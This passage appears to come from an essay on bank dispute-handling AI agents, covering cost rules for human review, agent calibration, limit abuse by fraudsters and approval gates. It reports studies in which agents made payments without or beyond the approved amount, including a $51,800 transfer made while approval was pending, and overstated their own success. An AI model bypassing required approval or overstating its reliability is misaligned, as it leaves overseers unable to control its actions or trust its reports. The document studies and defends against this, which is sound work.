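An escalation with a wrong reason is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the case does reach a person. Pai and Xian fail an agent for this, since a wrong reason can mislead the employee who receives the case, but they don't report how often it happened. In the example of the customer whom a fake bank employee persuaded by phone to approve a $140 charge, the agent might escalate her case as a disagreement with the shop. The reviewer would then probably look for an order and a delivery record. Both may exist, and the reviewer could deny the claim without asking about the phone call.

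A bank can find the last two errors by checking a sample of escalated cases. The first error occurs in cases that never reached a person, so to find it the bank also has to sample cases that the agent completed by itself, including those that looked routine.

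## Deciding which steps need a person

A bank that has sampled its agent's work knows roughly how often the agent gets a case wrong. It can then calculate which actions are worth paying a reviewer to check. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p_a is the probability of an error when the agent acts alone.
- p_h is the probability of an error when a reviewer checks the agent's proposal.
- L is the loss from an error.
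- c is the cost of a review.

### The break-even rule

When the agent acts alone, errors cost p_a × L per case on average. With a reviewer, the bank pays c every time, and the errors that slip through still cost p_h × L. Review is therefore worthwhile when

p_a × L > p_h × L + c

or, rearranged,

L > c / (p_a − p_h)

This holds only if p_a is greater than p_h. If the reviewer doesn't reduce the error rate, no loss is large enough to justify the expense of review.

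Suppose a customer disputes a payment of $400. The figures in this example are invented: the agent errs in 6% of cases, a reviewer brings that down to 3%, and a review costs $25. The break-even loss is $25 / 0.03, or about $833. But a $400 claim can lead to several decisions, and an error costs a different amount in each:

| Decision | Loss from an error | Average cost without review | Average cost with review |
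|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional credit, 80% recovered | $80 | $4.80 | $27.40 |
| Final refund, nothing recovered | $400 | $24 | $37 |
| Denial | $2,000 | $120 | $85 |

On these figures, the agent can post the provisional credit by itself and could even make the refund final, but a person should check denials. A wrong provisional credit here means one that the bank later has to take back, although paying it isn't an error where the law requires it.

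The result for denials depends on counting a wrongful denial as a $2,000 loss. If the bank counted only the $400 the customer was owed, the agent could deny the claim alone. The bank has good reasons to count more. After its case against Bank of America, the CFPB ordered Bank of America to pay customers a lump sum for harm suffered while their accounts were frozen, on top of the disputed payments, and to compensate anyone who could show a larger loss. Some customers had run up late fees and interest elsewhere, or missed phone and utility bills. The freezes caused much of that harm, so an ordinary denial will usually cost the customer less. Still, a loss of five times the payment is plausible for someone who needed the money for rent.

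*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of content moderation errors by the business a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave. A bank that did the same for disputes would assign a low cost to wrongful denials of customers who can't easily switch banks.

### Poor recovery and uncertain error rates

If the bank recovers a share r of its wrong credits, the loss on a payment of amount A is A × (1 − r). A $400 credit stays below the break-even loss of $833 even with no recovery, so the recovery rate affects the need for review only for credits above $833. The agent could credit up to about $4,170 without review at 80% recovery, but only about $1,670 at 50%. A $2,000 credit would therefore need a reviewer at a bank that recovers 50%, but not at one that recovers 80%.

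The bank has to use a recovery rate that fits the account, though, because its overall average is likely to be too optimistic for new accounts and accounts with low balances. It may get back 80% of all the credits it reverses, but that figure includes credits to customers who honestly forgot a purchase and still have the money. The bank most wants to avoid crediting customers who file false claims on purpose, and they will probably have emptied their accounts.

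The agent's error rate is also uncertain. If the 6% comes from 12 errors in 200 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. If p_h stays at 3%, the break-even loss is $5,000 at the low end of that range and about $360 at the high end, so the bank wouldn't know whether to review denials or even a $400 refund.

Keeping p_h fixed exaggerates the problem, because a reviewer who starts from the agent's proposal will miss more errors if there are more to miss. If the reviewer always catches half of the agent's errors, as in the example, the break-even loss ranges only from $500 to about $1,430, and a $2,000 denial needs human review across that whole range. The reviewer's catch rate matters as much to the calculation as the agent's error rate. If the reviewer caught only one error in ten, the break-even loss at a 6% error rate would be almost $4,200, and even the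 $2,000 denial wouldn't justify review.

### From reading machines to learning to defer

Chow (1957) studied character-recognition machines that could reject a case, meaning decline to answer. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. The result, now called Chow's rule, is to reject a case when the most likely answer isn't likely enough.

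*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions. Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection, which leaves the case to a person, at c. The machine should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no if it is below c, and otherwise reject the case. With c = 0.2, the probability that an answer is correct must be above 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so a bank only has to establish which side of each threshold a case falls on.

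Chow's rule doesn't account for mistakes by the person who receives the rejected case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models and also leaves these mistakes out. In the paper's rule, the agent escalates if its probability of being correct is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. For a $25 review and a $400 error, that threshold is 93.75%, so an agent with 94% accuracy would act alone. In our example, assuming that the reviewer is perfect halves the break-even loss from $833 to $417. A bank that makes this assumption will pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

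Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a second decider that may be wrong. The agent escalates when its chance of success falls below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the second decider is right and γ is the cost of escalating, including delay. With a 97% reliable reviewer and an escalation cost of $25, the threshold is 90.75% for the $400 refund and 95.75% for the $2,000 denial. This is the break-even rule in another form. Shaikh's second decider is a stronger language model, but the algebra is the same for a person.

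A related approach, called learning to defer, trains the model and its escalation rule together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, argue that the model should adapt to the particular expert who takes over. So the best cases to escalate are those where a person does better than the agent, which aren't always those where the agent does worst. If a teenager may have placed the disputed order on the family tablet, for example, a reviewer who has only the agent's file may also have to guess. Spending the $25 on a review then helps only if the reviewer can find out more, such as by phoning the customer.

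### What a queue does to the rule

The $25 covers the reviewer's time, but each case also delays the ones behind it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes this delay in the decision. Its system estimates the delay from the number of similar cases already waiting, and sends a case to a person only if the loss that review would avoid is greater than the delay it would cause. Lykouris and Weng criticise fixed thresholds because the numbers of cases and reviewers change over time. In their simulations, the method did considerably better than rules that ignored the queue, though they too assume that reviewers always find the right answer.

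If the delay costs d, the break-even loss becomes (c + d) / (p_a − p_h). A delay cost of $10 on a quiet day raises it from $833 to about $1,170. After a large data breach, d might reach $50, which would raise the break-even loss to $2,500, so a $2,000 denial would no longer justify a review.

If the bank followed this literally, it would let its agent deny claims alone just when its customers have suffered the most fraud. Bank of America reasoned in much the same way when it introduced its fraud filter. This reasoning wrongly assumes that the agent must make the same decision whether or not a reviewer is free, when it could instead pay the claim if no reviewer is available.

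Let p be the probability that the $400 claim is valid. Paying a false claim costs $400, and denying a valid one costs $2,000. If nobody is available to review the claim, paying is cheaper on average when p is above one in six. If a reviewer is available for $25 and, for simplicity, always right, the agent should pay by itself when p is above 93.75%, deny by itself when p is below 1.25%, and send everything in between to the reviewer. On a busy day, the bank should pay more of the doubtful claims or keep them open with the provisional credit in place, rather than deny more of them.

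This is why one confidence threshold for the whole agent is a bad idea. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's single threshold is not the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of answer. The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases the classifier declines to decide, with separate limits for positive and negative answers. A bank that has no dollar estimate it trusts for the cost of a wrongful denial could do something similar, for example by sending at most 5% of proposed refunds to reviewers and setting no maximum for proposed denials.

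### Choosing the triggers

The easiest way to trigger human review is to set a dollar limit, because ordinary software can check the amount. A limit works well for refunds, where the possible loss grows with the payment, but poorly for denials, where the harm also depends on how much money the customer has. Wrongly denying a $90 claim may hurt a customer with $100 in the account more than wrongly denying a $900 claim hurts a wealthy one. If a bank reviewed only its larger denials, the agent could deny small claims from its poorest customers without a person checking them.

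Being easy to undo is a good reason to let the agent take a step on its own, but some steps that are hard to undo don't need a person either. Cancelling a card is hard to undo, but an unnecessary cancellation does little harm beyond the price of a new card and some inconvenience, while a thief can keep spending as long as the request waits for approval. Filing a chargeback is also hard to undo, and the merchant bears the loss if it was a mistake. The bank therefore has to include other people's losses in L, or the rule will lead it to file too freely.

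Whether to escalate a case with weak evidence depends on why the evidence is weak. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to decide a case, ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the available information fits more than one answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a novel case as one for which the model had little or no training data. If a case is ambiguous because the merchant hasn't replied yet, escalating it straight away gives the reviewer the same incomplete file, so it is usually better to wait or to ask the customer for more information. Shaikh makes a similar point when he says his own formula ignores the value of waiting for another piece of evidence that might settle the question without extra effort.

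Bachar and colleagues built this distinction into their system. Their model can answer yes or no, or label a case inconclusive because there is too little evidence or because the policy doesn't cover it. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers. Gaps in the policy lead to a change in the guidelines or to retraining.

The second route fits unsettled law well. Suppose the bank doesn't know whether a purchase by a customer's own AI agent counts as authorised. If 20 reviewers handle 500 such disputes, they may decide identical claims differently. One lawyer should settle the question for all 500. Until then, the bank's agent should leave the claims open and credit customers' accounts where the law requires it. Even an expensive legal opinion can be worthwhile when its cost is spread over 500 cases.

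Customer vulnerability affects the harm from a wrong decision more than it affects the agent's error rate. A recently bereaved customer may have a simple claim, but she will suffer more if the bank gets it wrong. Backbase's list of triggers for human review includes vulnerability but doesn't separate credits from denials. Sending every vulnerable customer's case to a person would delay payment to the people who most need the money. The trigger should stop the agent from denying the claim or pressing the customer for documents, but still let it pay.

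A customer's request for a person is also a good reason to bring one in, partly because she may know something that doesn't fit the agent's questions. A dishonest customer can make the same request, but that costs the bank only $25. The request has to lead, within a reasonable time, to someone who can change the decision. Bank of America promised its cardholders representatives around the clock. But according to the CFPB, fewer than 300 contract workers took claims nationwide until September 2020, and callers waited nearly two hours on average between May and July.

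### Why the agent's own confidence isn't enough

A single instruction to escalate any case in which the agent is less than, say, 96% sure could replace most of these triggers only if the agent's confidence scores are calibrated. A calibrated agent is right in 96% of the cases where it reports 96% confidence.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Testers group cases by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out a weakness in this measure. An agent that is right 94% of the time and reports 94% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 6% of cases it gets wrong.

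Real agents have both problems. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then asked the same models to estimate whether the finished work was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Ability to tell success from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
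| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. Newer models may be better at this, and results from programming may not carry over to dispute handling, but a bank shouldn't assume that its agent is an exception.

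Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made all three less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so they were no better at separating the two. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01, but this kind of correction doesn't change which cases look safer than others. The other two models' estimates fell more on failed tasks, which is what a bank would want, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

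A bank that corrected its agent's scores in this way might find that nearly all of them were around 94%. With the thresholds from our example, every $2,000 denial would go to a reviewer, but no $400 refund would. The bank could have made the same routing decisions from the average error rate alone.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its errors in individual conditions ranged from a 38-point underestimate on loans to a 27-point overestimate on offensive comments. A bank should therefore check calibration separately for unauthorised payments, scams and first-party fraud, since errors may cancel out in the average.

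The models also had different confidence thresholds for acting on their own. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was around 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still usually escalated when its accuracy was close to 100%. If a bank leaves escalation to the model, switching models could flood reviewers with cases or leave them with almost none.

Telling the model the costs helped somewhat. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the smaller Qwen model chose correctly 62.0% of the time by default, 63.9% when the prompt stated the costs, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. Training on worked examples raised this to almost 100%, but in those tests the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. When the prompt omitted it, the model generated an optimistic one and did the arithmetic correctly, but made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio.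 Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, so the bank's main problem is getting a trustworthy probability.

Bachar and colleagues use a separate, much simpler model to predict whether the language model is right. It learns from cases with known answers, using the probabilities the language model assigned to each possible answer and its stated confidence. It gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than the existing measures they compared it with. The language model became overconfident when it reasoned step by step before answering, so the reasoning that helps a model weigh costs may also make its confidence less reliable.

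However, their results may not apply to denials. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, and their best threshold was near 50%. In our example, a review costs just over 1% of a wrongful denial, and the threshold is almost 96%. Checking calibration near that threshold takes a lot of data. To show that cases scored at 95% are correct 95% of the time, to within one percentage point, a bank would need about 1,800 such cases with reliably known outcomes.

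Shaikh argues that better calibration helps more than a cleverer escalation rule, and that confident errors do the most damage. A simple calculation supports him. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by five points, a threshold of 95.75% works like one of 90.75%, and the agent will deny claims on its own when it should have escalated them.

Gathering more evidence doesn't necessarily make an agent's confidence more reliable. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that noisy tools such as web search make agents overconfident. A bank's own ledger is cleaner than the web, but an agent may still give too much weight to a merchant's well-organized documents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which trains the agent so that its confidence at each step predicts how the whole task will end. That could let an agent escalate a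 dispute before filing anything. For now, low confidence is a useful extra reason to escalate, but a case that meets any other trigger should still go to a person, however confident the agent is.

### How customers can exploit a fixed limit

The break-even rule treats each claim separately, so a dishonest customer can exploit it by filing many small claims. Suppose the agent automatically credits any claim under $100. A customer who learns this can file 50 false claims of $90 and collect $4,500. Each claim is under the limit and far below the $833 at which review would be worth its cost. The 6% error rate doesn't apply to this customer, because all 50 credits are wrong.

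This has happened on a large scale, at least with simpler systems. The CFPB acknowledged that the surge of claims at Bank of America included a significant number from criminals who had obtained benefit cards and then filed false disputes to get more money.

A limit per customer deals with the simplest version. If the agent can credit one customer at most $200 in 90 days, it pays the first two claims, and the third goes to a reviewer. The bank has $180 at risk instead of $4,500. The reviewer should then look at all the claims together, because the loss that matters is their total.

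An honest customer can hit this limit too. Thieves often make many small payments with a stolen card, so a victim may report 50 charges of $90 in one message. The agent should treat them as one case worth $4,500, which easily justifies a $25 review, and the reviewer should be able to credit all the charges at once. The agent should not send the customer 50 separate requests for information, because she had no control over how many payments the thief made.

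Limits per customer don't stop a group that controls many accounts, so the bank also needs a daily limit on total automatic credits. Suppose it normally pays $6,000 a day in these credits and sets the limit at $12,000. If a group files 1,000 false claims of $90 from 1,000 accounts in one day, the agent pays out at most $12,000 that day instead of $90,000. The limit also reduces losses from a software fault that makes the agent credit everyone.

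After a real data breach, honest customers would reach the cap just as quickly, and the legal deadlines for crediting them would still apply. In the US, a bank can therefore take up to ten business days to investigate once the cap is reached, but it can't refuse credit for that reason. It should assign more reviewers instead. Backbase advises buyers to check that their own operations or risk staff can change a limit without the supplier's engineers. The bank could then adjust the cap during a breach without waiting for a software release.

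Random checks make any fixed limit harder to exploit. If reviewers see a random one in ten claims below $100, the probability that all 50 false claims escape review is about 0.5%. The reviewer also needs to see the customer's other claims, because a single false claim of $90 may look ordinary. Random checks also help the system learn. Lykouris and Weng point out that when people review only the cases a rule selects, the system learns nothing about the rest. Their method sends some cases to a person mainly so that the system can learn from the answer, and it keeps at most one of these cases waiting at a time so that they don't crowd out other cases.

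### Arguments over the final decision

Some people want a person to approve every final decision, including refunds. One reason is accountability, since an employee who signs off can be asked to explain the decision, and her manager can act if the explanation is poor. Another is that rare, large failures don't show up in an average error rate. An agent that misreads a rule will misread it in every case where it applies, which can mean thousands of errors. A third is that letting customers contest a decision afterwards helps only those who do. Until at least December 2021, Bank of America corrected its reversals of permanent refunds only for cardholders who asked it to reconsider.

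Reviewers' time is limited, and checking routine refunds would use up most of it. Suppose a bank has 80,000 refunds a year, averaging $100, and 20,000 denials. At the error rates given earlier, reviewing every refund would cost $2 million and prevent about $240,000 in errors. Reviewing a random 2% would cost $40,000 and find around 16 examples of a fault that affects 1% of refunds, which should be enough to notice the pattern. The bank could use the savings to spend $100 reviewing each denial instead of $25. Sampling finds a fault only after it has done some damage, so very large refunds would still need a person's approval beforehand. But having reviewers spend four times as long on each denial seems to offer better protection than having them sign off on everything.

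That reply leads to the second position, in which the agent approves claims automatically and a person reviews only denials. This fits the costs in our example, and it removes the reviewer from the decisions that customers are least likely to contest.

The weak point of approving refunds automatically while having a person review denials is that somebody other than the bank often pays for the refund. If the bank recovers the money through a chargeback, the merchant bears most of the cost of a wrong approval but has no say in how the bank sets its limits. Automatic approval is much easier to defend when the bank pays with its own money or the merchant has accepted the claim. The policy also gives the bank a reason to avoid recording denials. An agent that persuades customers to withdraw their claims would keep the reviewers' queue short, so withdrawals after a fraud report should be reviewed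 as denials.

A third view is that a language model shouldn't make any of these decisions. Andrick prefers fixed software and says that staff can trace each of its decisions back to a rule. A customer also can't talk such software into an exception, and it doesn't behave differently after the supplier updates a model.

The rules depend on facts that are usually in dispute in a fraud case. Fixed software can't tell from a customer's rambling message whether she read a security code out to a caller or typed it in herself. If an employee fills in that field, the bank still has to pay for the reading. If a language model does, its errors still affect the decision but are harder to see. Bank of America avoided the problem by choosing indicators that didn't require reading messages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has since ended its own 2022 order against the bank (Hill, 2026, *BofA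 Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*), but the statutory duty to investigate before denying a claim still stands.

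## How the approval gate works

A bank that wants a person to approve every final credit can build an approval gate, which is software outside the language model that won't post the credit until the bank's systems contain the right approval. The gate works whatever the model does. The bank could instead instruct the agent to "ask a reviewer before issuing a final credit", but this protects the bank only when the model follows the instruction.

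### Why an instruction isn't enough

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In some tasks, bank policy required the agent to get approval through a review queue before it waived a fee or moved more than $25,000, but the bank's tools would carry out the action with or without approval. In an audit of nine of these tasks, the agent had no matching approval in 41 of the 255 attempts where it took such an action (16%). Of those 41 attempts, the agent had no earlier approval in 31, paid more than the approved amount in five, and paid less in five.

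In one attempt, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence for a larger sum, requested approval for $51,800, read that the request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway. Because the manager approved the larger amount three minutes later, an end-of-day audit that only looked for a matching approval would have missed that the transfer came first.

Grok 4.7 made none of these mistakes in 67 attempts, while the other three models made them in 18% to 27% of theirs. An instruction can therefore work, but Grok 4.7's true failure rate could still be around 4%, and the bank would have to measure the rate again for each new model. The tasks also came from commercial banking, so the percentages may not apply to disputes.

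The wording of a rule also affects whether an agent follows it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied how a prompt phrased a regulation and what penalty it mentioned. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Gemini 3 Flash always followed one firmly worded version, but its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt mentioned a low penalty. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions and 64.2% of conditional ones. That test involved programming, but a sign-off rule is also conditional, because the agent has to ask for approval only if the credit is final.

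Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a gate called FORGE that treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. It checks each action before the action takes effect. One of their example rules is almost exactly what a bank needs:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The approval gate denies any action that calls a protected function without approval. Its rules are written in Datalog, which treats anything without a supporting fact as false, so an action counts as unapproved unless a recorded fact shows the approval. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the gate denies it.

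The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the gate and the facts the gate relies on are true. For a bank, the first condition means the agent's login can't have permission to post a final credit by any other route. If the agent also has an ungated tool for goodwill payments, it can send the customer the same money that way.

Under the second condition, only a reviewer logged in as themselves can create an approval. Otherwise, an agent that accepted a customer's false claim of approval, as many did in τ-Banking, could pass it to the gate as a real approval. The approval must also match the exact action. A gate that accepted any approval on the case would have stopped the 31 Bank-World attempts with no approval, but not the ten with the wrong amount.

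### From proposal to record

Suppose the agent has investigated our customer's $140 charge and found good evidence that a thief made it. Making her provisional credit permanent would take seven steps:

1. The agent calls the tool for a final credit and gives the dispute, the account and the amount. The gate treats this call as a proposal and doesn't run it yet.
2. Ordinary software checks the bank's policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending everything else to a person. A bank might forbid any reversal of a permanent refund and allow card freezes. A final credit would be on neither list, so it goes to a reviewer, as does any action the bank forgot to classify.
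3. The gate stores the complete call and asks a reviewer to approve it. In the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a reply that approval is pending, so it can tell the customer and get on with other work.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects the stored call. An approval covers one dispute, one account and one amount.
5. Immediately before execution, the gate checks that the approval is still valid and that nothing important has changed.
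6. The gate runs the stored call. The agent doesn't write the call a second time, so it can't change the amount. If the ledger doesn't respond, the gate has to find out whether the credit went through before it tries again, or it could pay twice.
7. The gate records what it did and why, including any refusal.

The fifth step is easy to leave out because the reviewer has already approved the credit, but hours or days may pass before the bank issues it.

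### The delegation contract

Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, build their design around this second check. Their "delegation contract" is a technical specification of what must be true when the bank commits to a payment. It starts from a mandate, the bank's grant of authority to the agent, which names the permitted actions, the limits and the dates. The gate then checks nine conditions:

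| Symbol | Condition | For the $140 final credit |
|---|---|---|
| I | The bank has confirmed who is acting | The agent and the reviewer are the ones assigned to the case |
| S | The action is within the mandate's scope | The agent may propose final credits on debit card disputes |
| P | The outcome complies with policy | The policy provides a refund for this kind of claim |
| Z | Evidence supports the facts that matter | The file shows why the bank believes a thief made the payment |
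| C | The model, tools, prompts and rules are the approved versions | Nobody has switched the model |
| H | The required human control is in place | The reviewer has approved this credit |
| ¬R | The bank hasn't withdrawn the agent's authority | Nobody has suspended the agent |
| K | Suitable funds can cover the possible losses | The bank can absorb $140 if the claim was false |
| W | The system can write a record | The record store is working |

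In symbols, with the subscripts left out, the gate gives permission A only if

A = I ∧ S ∧ P ∧ Z ∧ C ∧ H ∧ ¬R ∧ K ∧ W

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If any condition fails, the payment stays on hold. The payment must also fit under a shared cap, c + v ≤ B, where v is the new payment, B is the cap, and c is the amount already used (not the cost of a review, as it was earlier).

Human control, H, depends on which of three modes the mandate assigns to the action:

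- In automatic mode, H = U. The mandate permits the agent to act alone.
- In approval mode, H = valid(z) ∧ bind(z). The approval z must be current and must belong to this action, mandate, policy, software configuration and state of the case.
- In monitoring mode, H = V ∧ (τ ≤ T − t). An employee must be available, have enough information and have the power to stop the payment (V). The total time τ needed to detect a problem, notify the employee, assess it and stop the payment must fit between the event at time t and the commitment at time T.

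Under monitoring, a payment goes through unless an employee stops it, so monitoring is not sign-off. The employee may also have too little time to step in. If the bank posts a credit 30 minutes after the agent proposes it, and the employee typically needs 45 minutes to learn of a problem and respond, the credit will usually post before the employee can stop it.

The paper's main example is a payment of 60 units. The agent may handle up to 50 by itself, so this payment needs approval. Earlier payments have used 20, so this one would bring the total to 80, which is within the cap of 100. The bank assesses the payment at time 0 and is due to commit it at time 10. In one version, an important fact is unresolved at first. The missing evidence arrives at time 6, which makes any earlier approval out of date, and the approver renews it at time 7.

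If the bank withdraws the agent's authority at time 9, the check at time 10 holds the payment, while a system relying on the assessment at time 0 would release it. A withdrawal at time 11 comes too late to stop the payment. If another payment of 30 went through before the check, the total would reach 110, above the shared cap, and the gate would also hold the payment. The approval itself would remain valid because the contract checks the cap separately. Otherwise, every payment the bank made would cancel all the approvals in the queue.

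Condition K, which is less familiar, concerns funds that can cover only certain losses. In the example, a general fund of 6 can cover any loss, and a restricted fund of 4 can cover only losses on earlier payments. Under stress, the earlier payments lose 4 and the new one loses 6, so both losses are covered. If the general fund held 4 and the restricted fund held 6, the total would still be 10, but cover for the new loss would be 2 short. A check that compared only the totals wrongly accepted 69 of 576 test configurations. A bank would make the same mistake if it counted money recovered from one shop's chargeback as cover for a refund on a purchase from another.

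### What the tests show about rechecking

Kurz and colleagues ran their rules on 144 constructed cases, including payments and insurance claims. In some, the bank withdrew the agent's authority before commitment. In others, the evidence expired, the available funds shrank or the record store failed. A separately written reference program permitted 21 cases and blocked 123. Software that rechecked everything at commitment matched the reference program in all 144 cases. Software that relied on its earlier check released 23 of the 123 blocked cases and wrongly held one of the 21 permitted ones.

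The 23 cases were made up, so the count can't be used to estimate how often real payments would go wrong. The researchers chose the changes and their timing, and used no bank data. No language model made decisions in the tests. All the programs followed the same specification, so agreement between them doesn't show that the specification is right.

The tests also did not measure staff performance, because the software took as given whether a valid approval existed and how quickly an employee could stop a payment. In the paper's survey about a held payment, the 15 respondents gave the approach a median of 90 out of 100 for usefulness but 72 for how easy they expected it to be for staff. All 15 wanted a fuller explanation of parts of the design, including shared resources and communication with customers.

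The case for a second check rests mostly on logic, since the first check can't detect anything that happens after it. The constructed cases help identify which events a bank's software has to look for.

### When the case changes after approval

Suppose the reviewer approves the $140 credit, and the agent then finds that the bank also charged a $4 foreign transaction fee on the purchase. The approval doesn't cover $144, so the gate should refuse that amount and the agent should submit a new proposal for it.

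The same applies to a smaller amount. In five of Rupawalla's mismatches, GPT-6.1 Sol made a loan payment $20.47 below the amount the approver had specified. In a fraud dispute, a bank that credits $100 after a reviewer has approved $140 is denying the customer $40, and denials need human review more than any other decision.

A refund from the merchant is harder to catch because it leaves the proposal unchanged. If the merchant's $140 refund reaches the account five minutes after the reviewer approves the final credit, the proposal still has the right customer and amount. But with the provisional credit, the customer now has $280 for a $140 purchase. The gate has to check the account again after approval and treat the refund as new evidence that cancels the approval. The agent can then propose taking back the provisional credit, with the notice the law requires.

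*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes something the policy forbids. It recommends designing approval around the actions' combined effect. A reviewer who reads "the customer will have received $280 for a $140 payment" is more likely to spot the problem than one who reads "credit $140".

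In one Bank-World task, an agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Each entry looks reasonable alone, so an approval gate that checked them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

Two approvals can also arrive together. If our customer reported the charge once by chat and once by phone, two reviewers might each approve a credit for it. The gate should allow only one final credit per disputed payment. A limit of one credit per case file wouldn't prevent the duplicate, because the two reports have separate files.

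Approvals for different customers can also conflict if the credits share a cap. Kurz and colleagues give the example of two payments of 40 under a cap of 70. Either payment fits alone, but if the software checks both before it books either, both go through and the total reaches 80. Their design avoids this by checking the cap, reserving the money and writing the record in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. In 624 simulated orderings of two such payments, software that reused earlier checks of the available funds got 188 wrong, while software that checked again got none wrong.

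In 56 of the orderings, the bank still ended over its cap because the cap fell after the bank had committed the payments. The gate had worked correctly, and the remedy is for someone to review the bank's outstanding commitments.

### When nobody answers

An approval request can go unanswered because the reviewer is ill or the queue is too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide for developers, suggests that after a time limit the system can notify the reviewer again, proceed with a "safe default", or stop. A final decision on a dispute has no safe default, because approving the credit may pay a false claim and denying it may take money from an honest customer.

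Kurz and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which a timeout escalates the case but never grants permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise keeps an escalated action suspended until somebody responds. This makes sense because a reviewer's silence contains no information about the claim. If silence counted as approval, the bank would check the fewest cases when its reviewers were busiest. A fraudster who discovered this could get claims approved without review by filing enough of them to fill the queue.

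To keep held cases from being forgotten, the contract requires each one to have a responsible employee, a deputy, a permitted next action, a date for review and a date for updating the customer. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid every invalid payment by holding every case, and that their tests don't show that held cases eventually get resolved.

Legal deadlines still apply while a case is on hold. The bank can meet the deadline for provisional credit with a separate automatic rule. For our customer, the tenth business day was 17 March. If the bank hasn't decided by then and no exemption applies, ordinary software credits the $140 provisionally. It needs only the date of her report, the amount, the account and confirmation that she hasn't already received the credit. Under the contract, this is a separate action in automatic mode, and the final credit stays in the reviewer's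 queue for approval.

This rule requires one change to the Kurz design, which holds a payment if any check fails. Holding works for outgoing payments that the bank is free to delay. But when the bank is legally required to pay a credit, reaching the cap or running short of funds should alert a manager without stopping the payment.

The final decision has its own deadline, 1 June in this example. If no reviewer had answered by then, a US bank could probably have software make the credit permanent, because the CFPB lets banks correct an error in the customer's favour without investigating. Those credits would be final without sign-off, so the bank should authorise and count them as automatic refunds. A bank that wants a person to approve every final credit has to escalate unanswered cases early enough for somebody to read the file, perhaps to a supervisor after two days and to the head of the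 team two weeks before the deadline.

### Approvals that fit only one transaction

A gate can compare an approval with a payment field by field. ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment software, proposes doing this cryptographically. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes a digest of each transaction, a code derived from details such as the payer, recipient, account, amount, currency and expiry time. Changing any of these details produces a different digest.

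The system provisionally reserves the money before it asks for approval, so that no other payment can use it. The approver approves a digest of the payment instruction and must have their own authority for that kind of transaction. The system then checks the policy and evidence again, confirms the reservation, and issues a single-use credential that expires within seconds or minutes. The software that sends the payment recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send, and doesn't pay if the result differs from the approved digest.

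In the company's example, two people have to approve a $60,000 transfer to a supplier. If somebody changes the supplier's account number after the first approval, the digest changes, and both people have to approve the new version. European payment rules already apply a narrower version of this idea by tying a customer's authentication code to one amount and one payee.

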